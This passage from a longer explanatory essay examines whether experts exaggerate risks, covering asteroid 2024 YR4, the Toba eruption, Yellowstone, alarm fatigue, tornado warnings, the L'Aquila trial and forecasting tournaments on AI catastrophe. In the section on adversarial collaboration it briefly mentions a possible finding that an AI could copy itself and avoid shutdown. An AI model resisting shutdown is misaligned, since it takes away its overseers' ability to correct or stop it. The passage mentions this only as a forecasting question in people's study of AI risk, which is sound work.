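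Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, in December 2024. A month later, its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network then sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The odds peaked at just over 3% on 18 February 2025 and fell below 0.01% within a week. Milligan (2025) noted in *Why we are so scared of space* that they were around 0.001% by mid-March.

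Correct estimates of the danger often fall later, though someone who saw only the headlines might conclude that experts had exaggerated and then backed down. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long when it reaches Earth's orbit, with all positions equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is 1%.

If better observations shorten the line to a third of its length, there is a one-in-three chance that Earth is still on it. If it is, the odds of impact rise to 3%. Otherwise they fall to zero. The average of these outcomes is still 1%, as the martingale property requires. Even at 3%, the asteroid will miss 97 times out of 100, and astronomers will find this out when they shorten the line again. The odds for an asteroid that reaches 3% therefore usually climb and then collapse.

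A possible impact on the Moon took longer to rule out. As astronomers improved their estimate of the asteroid's orbit, the chance of a lunar impact rose to about 4%. By then the asteroid was too faint for most telescopes, and astronomers widely expected not to see it again until 2028. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how an international team found two narrow opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. The new measurement was accurate to within 50 thousandths of an arcsecond, compared with 700 for the previous prediction, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

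On 5 March 2026, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact and predicted that the asteroid would pass 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface. NASA also ruled out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years. More than six months later, the headline of *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032* (Parolari, 2026) still mentioned the kilometre-wide crater that an impact on the Moon would create.

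The team put effort into work that made the asteroid seem less dangerous, when they could have left the question open until 2028. But this is weak evidence about motivated reasoning, because they had almost no freedom to choose the estimate. Computer programs at JPL and in Europe independently calculate the odds of impact from observations that anyone can download, and the results go online, so an astronomer who wanted the odds to stay high would have no way to keep them there.

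### Did a volcano nearly wipe out humanity?

Specialists on supervolcanoes have no equivalent of these programs. A supervolcano is a volcano that has produced an eruption of magnitude 8 or more, which throws out roughly 1,000 cubic kilometres of ash and rock. About 74,000 years ago, Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, produced the largest eruption of the past two million years.

In 1992, Michael Rampino and Stephen Self estimated that sulphur from the Toba eruption had cooled the northern hemisphere by 3 to 5°C. In 1998, the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose connected this "volcanic winter" to genetic evidence that everyone alive today descends from a surprisingly small population. He proposed that the eruption had killed most people, leaving at most about 10,000 survivors, mainly in tropical refuges. If he was right, a similar eruption might threaten humanity's survival.

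Archaeologists then looked for signs of the catastrophe. In 2007, Michael Petraglia and colleagues reported in Science that people at Jwalapuram, in southern India, had made similar stone tools before and after Toba's ash fell there. In 2018, Eugene Smith and colleagues reported in Nature that people at Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, had thrived through the eruption. The researchers used microscopic fragments of volcanic glass to place the eruption in the site's timeline. In 2024, John Kappelman and colleagues described a site in Ethiopia where people ate more fish after the eruption, probably because a drier climate had left fish trapped in shrinking pools.

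Sediment from Lake Malawi also counts against a severe volcanic winter in East Africa. In 2013, Christine Lane and colleagues found glass from the Toba eruption in the sediment, but no sign of the cooling expected under Ambrose's hypothesis. In 2018, Chad Yost and colleagues examined plant remains from the same lake at much finer intervals and found little lasting change in vegetation.

Ambrose continued to defend the hypothesis, replying to early critics in 2003. In 2009, he, Martin Williams and colleagues published evidence from pollen and the chemistry of ancient soils in India, which suggested that grassland or open woodland had replaced forest after the eruption. Petraglia's side disputed what this implied for people. Ambrose's original hypothesis included tropical refuges, which makes some of the archaeology less decisive, since a site where people survived could have been a refuge.

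This defence is partly fair. Stone tools show that someone was alive at a site, but not how many people had died elsewhere, and no human bones were found at Jwalapuram to show who made the tools there. But each new site where people carried on makes a near-extinction less likely. A defender who treats every such site as another refuge will never have to lower their estimate of the harm Toba did. Most researchers now doubt that Toba caused the genetic bottleneck. It may instead reflect small groups of people founding new populations as they spread out of Africa.

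Ambrose's persistence resembles that of the prostate cancer researchers who trusted links they had found themselves. He had a stake in a published theory about the past, but an anthropologist's career does not depend on volcanoes being dangerous in the future. Petraglia had a published position too, so the dispute is better evidence about attachment to one's own theory than about a career that depends on a hazard.

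### More frequent eruptions, perhaps milder winters

Volcanologists and climate scientists were among those who questioned the severity of the cooling. In 2002, the volcanologist Clive Oppenheimer argued that Toba might have cooled the world by only about 1°C. Estimates from later computer models have varied widely. In 2009, Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a drop of up to about 10°C, while in 2010 Claudia Timmreck and colleagues got a peak drop of about 3.5°C.

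Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the sulphate particles that form after an eruption. Small particles reflect more sunlight for their weight and stay in the air longer than large ones, which also trap more of the heat that Earth gives off. In 2024, Zachary McGraw and colleagues, at NASA and Columbia University, varied particle size in a climate model and found that even the largest eruptions might cool the world by no more than about 1.5°C, though smaller particles would cause much more severe cooling. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has measured the particles from a super-eruption and a severe winter remains possible.

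Estimates of how often such eruptions happen, however, have risen. In 2004, scientists estimated that super-eruptions occurred once every 45,000 to 714,000 years. In 2018, Jonathan Rougier and colleagues shortened this interval to between 5,200 and 48,000 years, with a best estimate of 17,000. They used a database of large eruptions over the past 100,000 years and corrected for those missing from the geological record, since traces of older eruptions are more likely to have eroded or gone unnoticed.

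The best estimate of the chance of a super-eruption in the next century is about 0.6%, compared with 0.2% or less under the 2004 range. Rougier, a statistician, worked with volcanologists, and the higher estimate made their subject more important. The increase is consistent with the influence of a career stake, but also with an honest correction for missing data.

Rougier also warned that the result did not mean another super-eruption was overdue, though humanity had been slightly lucky. The last known one was about 25,000 years ago, in New Zealand. If super-eruptions happen at random, every 17,000 years on average, a gap at least that long should occur almost a quarter of the time.

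Some researchers have used estimates of eruption frequency to ask for funding. In 2022, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argued in Nature that the world was badly unprepared for large eruptions and compared the small sums spent on them with NASA's spending on planetary defence. They focused mainly on magnitude-7 eruptions, which are smaller but much more frequent than supereruptions. Their request is reasonable if the estimates are right, and the funding would also benefit their field.

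### Yellowstone and the word "overdue"

Scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) regularly tell the public that the Yellowstone volcano is not about to erupt, even though their agency runs the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory with several partners and so might seem to benefit from public fear of the volcano. Since 2018 the scientists and their partners have published a weekly column that explains earthquakes, ground movements and rumours.

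The USGS rejects the common claim that Yellowstone is "overdue" for a giant eruption. The volcano had giant explosive eruptions about 2.08 million, 1.3 million and 631,000 years ago. The average gap is about 725,000 years, so even if eruptions were regular, the next would be nearly 100,000 years away. USGS scientists add that volcanoes do not erupt on a schedule and that an average of only two gaps means very little. They consider a steam explosion or a lava flow much more likely than another giant eruption. In 2018, the USGS ranked Yellowstone 21st among American volcanoes by overall threat.

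The agency has other volcanoes to watch, so a calm Yellowstone does not threaten its survival. It also has to answer calls from worried visitors, and a false prediction would hurt its credibility. At Long Valley in eastern California, another giant volcanic crater, the agency had already learned how much harm a warning could do.

In May 1980, a week after Mount St Helens erupted in Washington State and killed 57 people, four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 shook the area around Long Valley. Scientists later found that the ground in the crater had risen by roughly 25 centimetres. In May 1982, the USGS issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard", the lowest of its three levels of alert. The Los Angeles Times published the story before officials had briefed the nearby ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. Many residents were furious and blamed the agency for falling property prices and lost business.

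No eruption followed. In 1983 the USGS replaced its three levels with a single formal warning, and the notice lapsed without a dramatic announcement that the danger was over. In 1990, the economist Richard Bernknopf and colleagues studied the effects of the notice and earlier earthquake warnings. They found that investment had suffered and homeowners believed their houses had lost value, but the number of recreational visitors had not fallen. A national recession in 1982 probably caused some of the damage that residents blamed on the USGS.

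After Mount St Helens, volcanologists had a strong reason to fear missing an eruption. At Long Valley they learned that they could also be penalized for a needless alarm, at least when the people who lose money know whom to blame. This may partly explain the calm tone of volcanologists at Yellowstone.

### When specialists calm the public

In several of these cases, experts told a frightened public not to worry, which is evidence against the idea that a career stake makes experts exaggerate every danger in their field. Boslough, who helped to show that small asteroids could do more damage than people had thought, has also led a study on correcting misinformation about impacts, as David reports. He also co-wrote *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization* (Harris, Boslough and colleagues, 2015), a review that describes impacts as a "permanent threat to our civilization". The Alan Harris who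 called the remaining toll negligible in 2008 is another co-author, though the first author is a different Alan Harris. Someone can consistently believe that asteroids will threaten civilisation over millions of years and that a current news story about an impact is nonsense.

Organisations that publicise a hazard may behave differently from the scientists who study it. In September 2003, newspapers warned of "Armageddon" from an asteroid called 2003 QQ47. Astronomers had observed it for only a week and could not yet rule out an impact with Earth in 2014. In an opinion article, *Near Earth, but far out*, Kaplinsky (2003) blamed a British government information centre on asteroids for the scare. The centre's staff may have thought they were keeping the public informed, but a centre set up to tell people about asteroids would have little to do if it ignored unlikely impacts.

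Experts' efforts to calm the public are weaker evidence against the stake hypothesis than they first appear. Journalists gain readers from frightening stories, so an expert can be less alarming than the newspapers and still overestimate the risk. Rejecting a wild claim about next year also helps experts stay credible when they warn about the next century. And it is easier for experts to correct other people's exaggerations than to lower their own estimates.

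Harris's work is better evidence, because it lowered the field's estimate of the risk. But the field's funding then grew. NASA spent about $4 million on near-Earth objects in 2009, the year after Harris called the remaining risk negligible. Ten years later, its planetary defence budget was about $150 million, much of it for DART. Astronomers never had to choose between reporting a lower risk and keeping their funding, so their case does not properly test the hypothesis.

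## What repeated false alarms do to those who hear them and those who issue them

Asteroid and volcano specialists rarely raise a public alarm, so their false alarms are too few to analyze statistically. Hospital monitors and tornado forecasters produce enough false alarms for researchers to study how often they occur, how people respond, and what persuades institutions to issue fewer.

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many earlier ones have proved false or unimportant. The scoping review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* found no universally accepted definition, and some of the publications it covers never define the term.

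### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose a detector looks for an event that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. It detects 99% of real events and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks where there is no event. In 100,000 checks, it detects 99 of the 100 real events and gives 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

The alarm is still strong evidence. It is about 20 times as likely when the event is present as when it is absent, so it raises the odds of an event from 1:999 to about 1:50. Silence is even stronger evidence, because it lowers the chance of an event from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 95,000.

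Catching every real event would hardly change the 2%, but cutting the mistakes from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 17%. A better detector could achieve this. The owner could also set the existing one to go off only at stronger signs, but it would then miss more real events.

### Alarms in hospitals

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days in March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. Ordinary movements, such as brushing one's teeth, can look like a dangerous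 rhythm on the monitor.

One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, produced 45% of the alarms they checked, so the overall figure depends heavily on that person. But many of the true alarms did not matter either. Excluding a patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm. Only 12 were for episodes that reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died.

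*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly staff responded to 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, whereas Drew and colleagues only counted alarms. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 128 alarms per hour was associated with a one-second delay in confirming high-severity alarms. For low-severity alarms, fewer than five extra alarms per hour were associated with the same delay, so 128 would correspond to a delay of nearly half a minute.

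The staff seem to have kept up their response to the most important alarms. The delays may also have come from workload rather than distrust, since there are probably more sick patients in hours with many alarms. And staff could confirm an alarm without examining the patient.

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms by changing settings, training staff and improving equipment. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed such efforts and linked programmes that combine several measures to fewer alarms that need no action and to safer monitoring. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026), a more cautious review of 13 publications, only eight of them primary reports, found that some alarm outcomes improved. It found little direct evidence on whether staff then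 watched patients better or whether the improvements lasted, and no proof that combined programmes work better than single measures.

*Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, a before-and-after trial among anaesthesia staff at one hospital, also reported good results but noted that patient outcomes still needed measuring. Hospitals can therefore make their wards quieter, but it is less certain that this saves lives.

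### Do people ignore tornado warnings?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning nobody confirmed a tornado in the warned area while the warning was in effect. If this makes people complacent, tornadoes should do more harm in places that have had more false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings proved false. In a regression on casualties from 1986 to 2004 that held other factors constant, a false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. However, the study had no record of whether anyone had ignored a warning. Forecasters may give more false alarms where tornadoes are hard to see. Residents there may also have trouble seeing them, which could raise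 the death toll even if nobody ignored a warning.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people by phone about what they had done, each within a few weeks of one of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010. Where a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken protective action were about 18% lower. But people's impressions of how common false alarms were did not predict what they did, and bore little relation to the actual ratio. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of their counties had ratios above 50%.

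Only 11% of sampled households responded to the phone survey. Everyone in a county also shares the same false alarm ratio, so the result depends on comparing 17 counties, regardless of the number of respondents.

A larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. Given the margins of error, each ten-point rise in the ratio could have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 6%, a third of the drop Trainor and colleagues found. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because they paid more attention to the weather.

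Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington ran an experiment on winter weather warnings. Lim and colleagues report that lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly change how many people complied. But giving the probability of bad weather increased trust and compliance, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

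The studies measured different things in different places. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor's team asked about an event from a few weeks earlier, and Lim's team asked about warnings that people might have received long before. In the southeastern counties, the average false alarm ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. An increase from 80% to 100% may make little difference to people who already expect most warnings to be false.

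The official false alarm ratio may also poorly measure what people experience. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described an event that did not happen as predicted, 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and 7% described a siren test or malfunction. If a tornado strikes elsewhere in the county, someone whose house it misses may remember the warning as a false alarm, even though forecasters recorded it as a success.

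The evidence therefore gives hazard experts some reason to fear raising false alarms, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. They can also lose trust by missing events. Lim and colleagues report that, in a survey of a large region by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond to warnings.

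### When institutions accepted fewer alarms

The San Francisco hospital had made some of its monitors more sensitive than the manufacturer recommended. Under the factory settings, one heart rhythm that needs no treatment according to guidelines produced only a silent message. The hospital gave it an audible warning, which sounded 4,361 times during the study and was false 95% of the time. The hospital had also lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 beats a minute to 130. A patient whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 set off 15,433 alarms in six days because nobody adjusted the limit. The hospital had made other alarms less intrusive, but an administrator who would be blamed more for a missed emergency than for false alarms would be reluctant to silence an alarm that might one day be real.

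Partly because of a death in 2010, American hospitals came to risk getting into trouble for having too many alarms as well as for missing an emergency. A patient at a well-known hospital had a cardiac arrest after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert in 2013 and made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that the commission and the Food and Drug Administration had both attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

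The National Weather Service first reduced the area of its tornado warnings. Until October 2007, it warned whole counties, and Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* (Sutter and Erickson, 2010) valued that time at $2.7 billion a year. The service then switched to smaller areas drawn around each storm. As a result, fewer people far from a storm were warned, and forecasters didn't have to wait for stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The change barely affected the share of tornadoes they warned of in advance.

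They did begin to require stronger evidence in 2012. In May 2011, a tornado in Joplin, Missouri, had directly killed 159 people, even though the first siren sounded more than 20 minutes before it touched down. Most of the residents the service interviewed for its *NWS Central Region Service Assessment* (2011) had not taken shelter until they had some further sign, such as seeing the tornado or hearing a second siren. They had heard the sirens so often that they no longer trusted them. Some of those soundings were for severe winds rather than tornadoes, because local policy was to use the sirens for both. The assessment recommended reducing the perception of false alarms while detecting as many severe storms as before.

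Forecasters could not achieve the second aim with their existing skill. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes in advance in 2011, but only about half in 2013 to 2016. The average notice fell from about 19 minutes to 16, and the false alarm ratio fell too. Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory to measure how well forecasters could tell dangerous storms from harmless ones, and separately how much evidence they required before warning. They found that forecasters had begun to require more evidence, while their skill had not changed. At that level of skill, lowering the false alarm ratio by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by about two.

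Severe thunderstorm warnings, which nobody had been pressing the service to reduce, changed little or not at all in 2012. This makes it more likely that the calls for fewer false alarms after Joplin caused the change in tornado warnings. Most of the additional tornadoes that the service missed were weak, which limited the harm. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that reducing false alarms had merit.

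In both cases, institutions acted after people had died despite an alarm, and they could justify reducing the number of alarms as a way to save lives. They did not have to say that heart attacks or tornadoes were less dangerous than they had claimed, and nobody's job depended on keeping the old settings. Tornado forecasters also have official targets for false alarms, detection and advance notice. Few experts on pandemics or supervolcanoes have their warnings tracked in this way.

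### The L'Aquila trial

Experts can face criminal charges for reassuring the public about a hazard. Small tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when members of an official risk commission met there on 31 March 2009. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, with manslaughter. Eos reports that the charges covered 29 of the deaths and accused the seven of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, prosecutors said De Bernardinis's statements had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake.

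In October 2012, a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, wrote that they had taken part uncritically in a "media operation" (Physics World). On 10 November 2014, an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13 (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, 2014). On 20 November 2015, Italy's highest court confirmed the scientists' acquittal (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

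The final verdicts are much less frightening for scientists than the 2012 headlines. But the six lived with their convictions for two years and waited another year for the final ruling, and the man who had reassured the public stayed convicted. An adviser could reasonably conclude that it is safer to let someone else reassure the public. After the Long Valley warning, by contrast, residents blamed the US Geological Survey for financial losses, not deaths.

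The L'Aquila case is evidence about the consequences experts can face for reassuring the public. It reveals little about how experts revise their risk estimates, because the commission had not started with a high estimate and then lowered it after good news. The verdicts also do not establish whether seismologists elsewhere became slower to calm the public.

### A sensitive alarm or a stubborn expert?

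A string of false alarms may only mean that an expert warns at a low probability, though people often treat it as proof that the expert refuses to lower an estimate. In the first example, 98% of the detector's alarms are false, so an owner who says that each alarm has a 2% chance of being real is right.

Suppose two forecasters each issue ten warnings about separate hazards, nobody takes precautions, and nothing happens. One gave each hazard a 2% chance and the other gave each a 40% chance. Ten quiet outcomes in a row would occur about 82% of the time if the first forecaster's figures were right, but only about 0.6% of the time if the second's were. The two have the same record of false alarms, but only the second has strong reason to reconsider, and would be stubborn to give the next similar hazard a 40% chance without new evidence to justify it.

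The first forecaster may still be warning too often, if the burden of the precautions outweighs their benefit. That forecaster can fix this by warning only at a higher probability, as the tornado forecasters did in 2012, without anyone changing their mind about the danger. Raising the threshold would not correct the second forecaster's estimates, and might leave many of the warnings in place.

A career stake could make experts less skilled at judging a risk or too cautious about it. Brooks and Correia could separate skill from caution because they had 31 years of warnings to analyse. WHO lost credibility over swine flu, but it declares pandemics so rarely that nobody can analyse its decisions in the same way. For such rare hazards, outsiders can tell poor skill from excessive caution only if experts put a number on the risk, which American officials refused to do in 1976.

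## Forecasting contests and surveys on AI risk

Researchers have collected estimates from hundreds of people of the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some of these people work on preventing such a catastrophe, while others have no job that depends on how large the risk is. In several studies, participants encountered opposing arguments and then estimated the risk again.

### How experts explain failed forecasts

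The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed many of the methods behind these studies. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, their forecasts were little more accurate than chance and less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends.

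For some forecasts, Tetlock also recorded how much the experts thought an outcome should change their minds. Before they knew what would happen, they estimated how likely the outcome was if their own view of a country was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Tetlock used their own estimates to calculate the likelihood ratio, so they could not later object that he had overrated the evidence. Experts whose forecasts succeeded changed their minds by fairly close to the amount this ratio implied, while those whose forecasts failed changed theirs much less than it implied.

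Tetlock catalogued the reasons they gave, which he called belief system defences. Some experts said the conditions for their forecast had never held, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said they had almost been right. For example, people who had expected Soviet communism to survive pointed out that the August 1991 coup nearly succeeded. Experts also said that the event they had predicted would still happen, that politics is too unpredictable for one wrong forecast to count, or that they had made the right mistake, since overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it.

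People who warned about other hazards have used similar defences. The writer who, in January 2000, listed sixteen more critical dates for Y2K was saying that the harm was still coming. David Sencer's view that it is better to overreact to flu than to underreact is a version of the "right mistake" defence. Any of these defences may be true. In 1995, Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence, so someone who had forecast the break-up of Canada was almost right. But bias better explains why experts rarely looked for close calls when their forecasts had succeeded.

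Tetlock sorted the experts by how they thought and found that those who explained most events with one big idea were the most reluctant to update their views after a forecast failed. Attachment to a theory seems to make experts slower to update. Tetlock did not compare experts whose income depended on a danger with experts whose income did not.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 may not be proved wrong for decades, so the forecaster may never have to defend a failed forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

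From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored contests. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, debated again and submitted new forecasts.

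The institute offered prizes for good written arguments. For questions about years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best scored highest. This gave everyone a reason to understand the other side but did not directly reward anyone for changing their own mind.

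The researcher Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

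Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. People sometimes confuse these figures with the median probabilities of extinction from all causes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives those medians as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants followed Bayes' rule, but less so if people seek evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to face embarrassing feedback. In support of the second explanation, they found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried others were.

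This fits Drobner's finding that people judged their own test performance more neutrally when they expected to learn the truth soon. But an honest forecaster who thinks the danger will come from systems far more capable than today's should also make ordinary forecasts about next year and alarming ones about 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain this way, though it could come from spending a lot of time with like-minded colleagues.

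The two groups' forecasts were also proportionally closer for longer periods. The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100. Very small probabilities are hard to judge, so the 2030 ratio may mean little. Still, the pattern suggests that the groups disagreed partly about when the danger would arrive.

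The tournament gives a little evidence that experts who understood other people's views were less worried. Among the fifth of AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also had an advantage in reciprocal scoring, because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them may have discussed forecasts together for years.

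### Checking the short-run forecasts

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters a 2.3% chance. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

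These results should have moved both groups towards expecting faster progress, and superforecasters should have moved further. On the Olympiad question alone, the result was nearly four times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions favours the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one, but this assumes the questions were independent. They all depended on how fast language models improved, so the true ratio is probably much closer to four.

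The evidence concerns the speed of AI progress, and a person can expect rapid progress without expecting extinction. But Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Evidence that such AI will arrive sooner should therefore raise both groups' estimates of the risk.

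Over all the scored questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts made the larger error. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants who expected technology to change quickly did better on AI and worse on climate. Participants' accuracy had almost no relationship with how large they thought the long-term risks were. A good record on the questions scored so far therefore does not settle whose forecast for 2100 to trust.

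In an earlier contest, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The superforecasters were slow to accept surprising evidence even though their careers did not depend on AI progress being slow. The researchers may have improved faster because they knew more about why the first year's forecasts had failed.

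### Eight weeks of argument

Some critics thought that the tournament's participants had spent too little time on AI to understand each other. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. It had 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated online and in video calls, and each could summarise the other's arguments well.

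At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, but the concerned group's were still about 210 times as high, down from about 330 times.

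Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. A simple theory of stakes would not predict this result, because these participants were the most likely to have a career stake in the danger. But three of the six said they lowered their estimates because politicians and the public had taken AI risk more seriously after the release of the AI model GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. These three thought precautions had become more likely, so they could lower their estimates and still stand by their original warnings, as Peter de Jager did when he credited repairs for reducing the threat from Y2K. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a factual argument, which was about how often other species had survived the arrival of humans.

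Five of the sceptics raised their estimates because they had reconsidered, one raised an estimate to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Sceptics in the project saw more of the opposing case than the concerned participants did, because they read essays making the case for AI risk and attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The results are therefore better evidence about whether argument can alarm sceptics than about whether it can reassure specialists. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

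Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what could change people's minds by 2030. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic thought this had a 1% chance of happening but would raise the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic.

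Each group cared a lot about whether people it trusted would change their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if respected AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, became much less worried. For sceptics, the most informative event was other superforecasters becoming more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable for each person, but a field could respond slowly to new evidence if everyone waited for someone else to change their mind first.

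### Surveys before and after an argument

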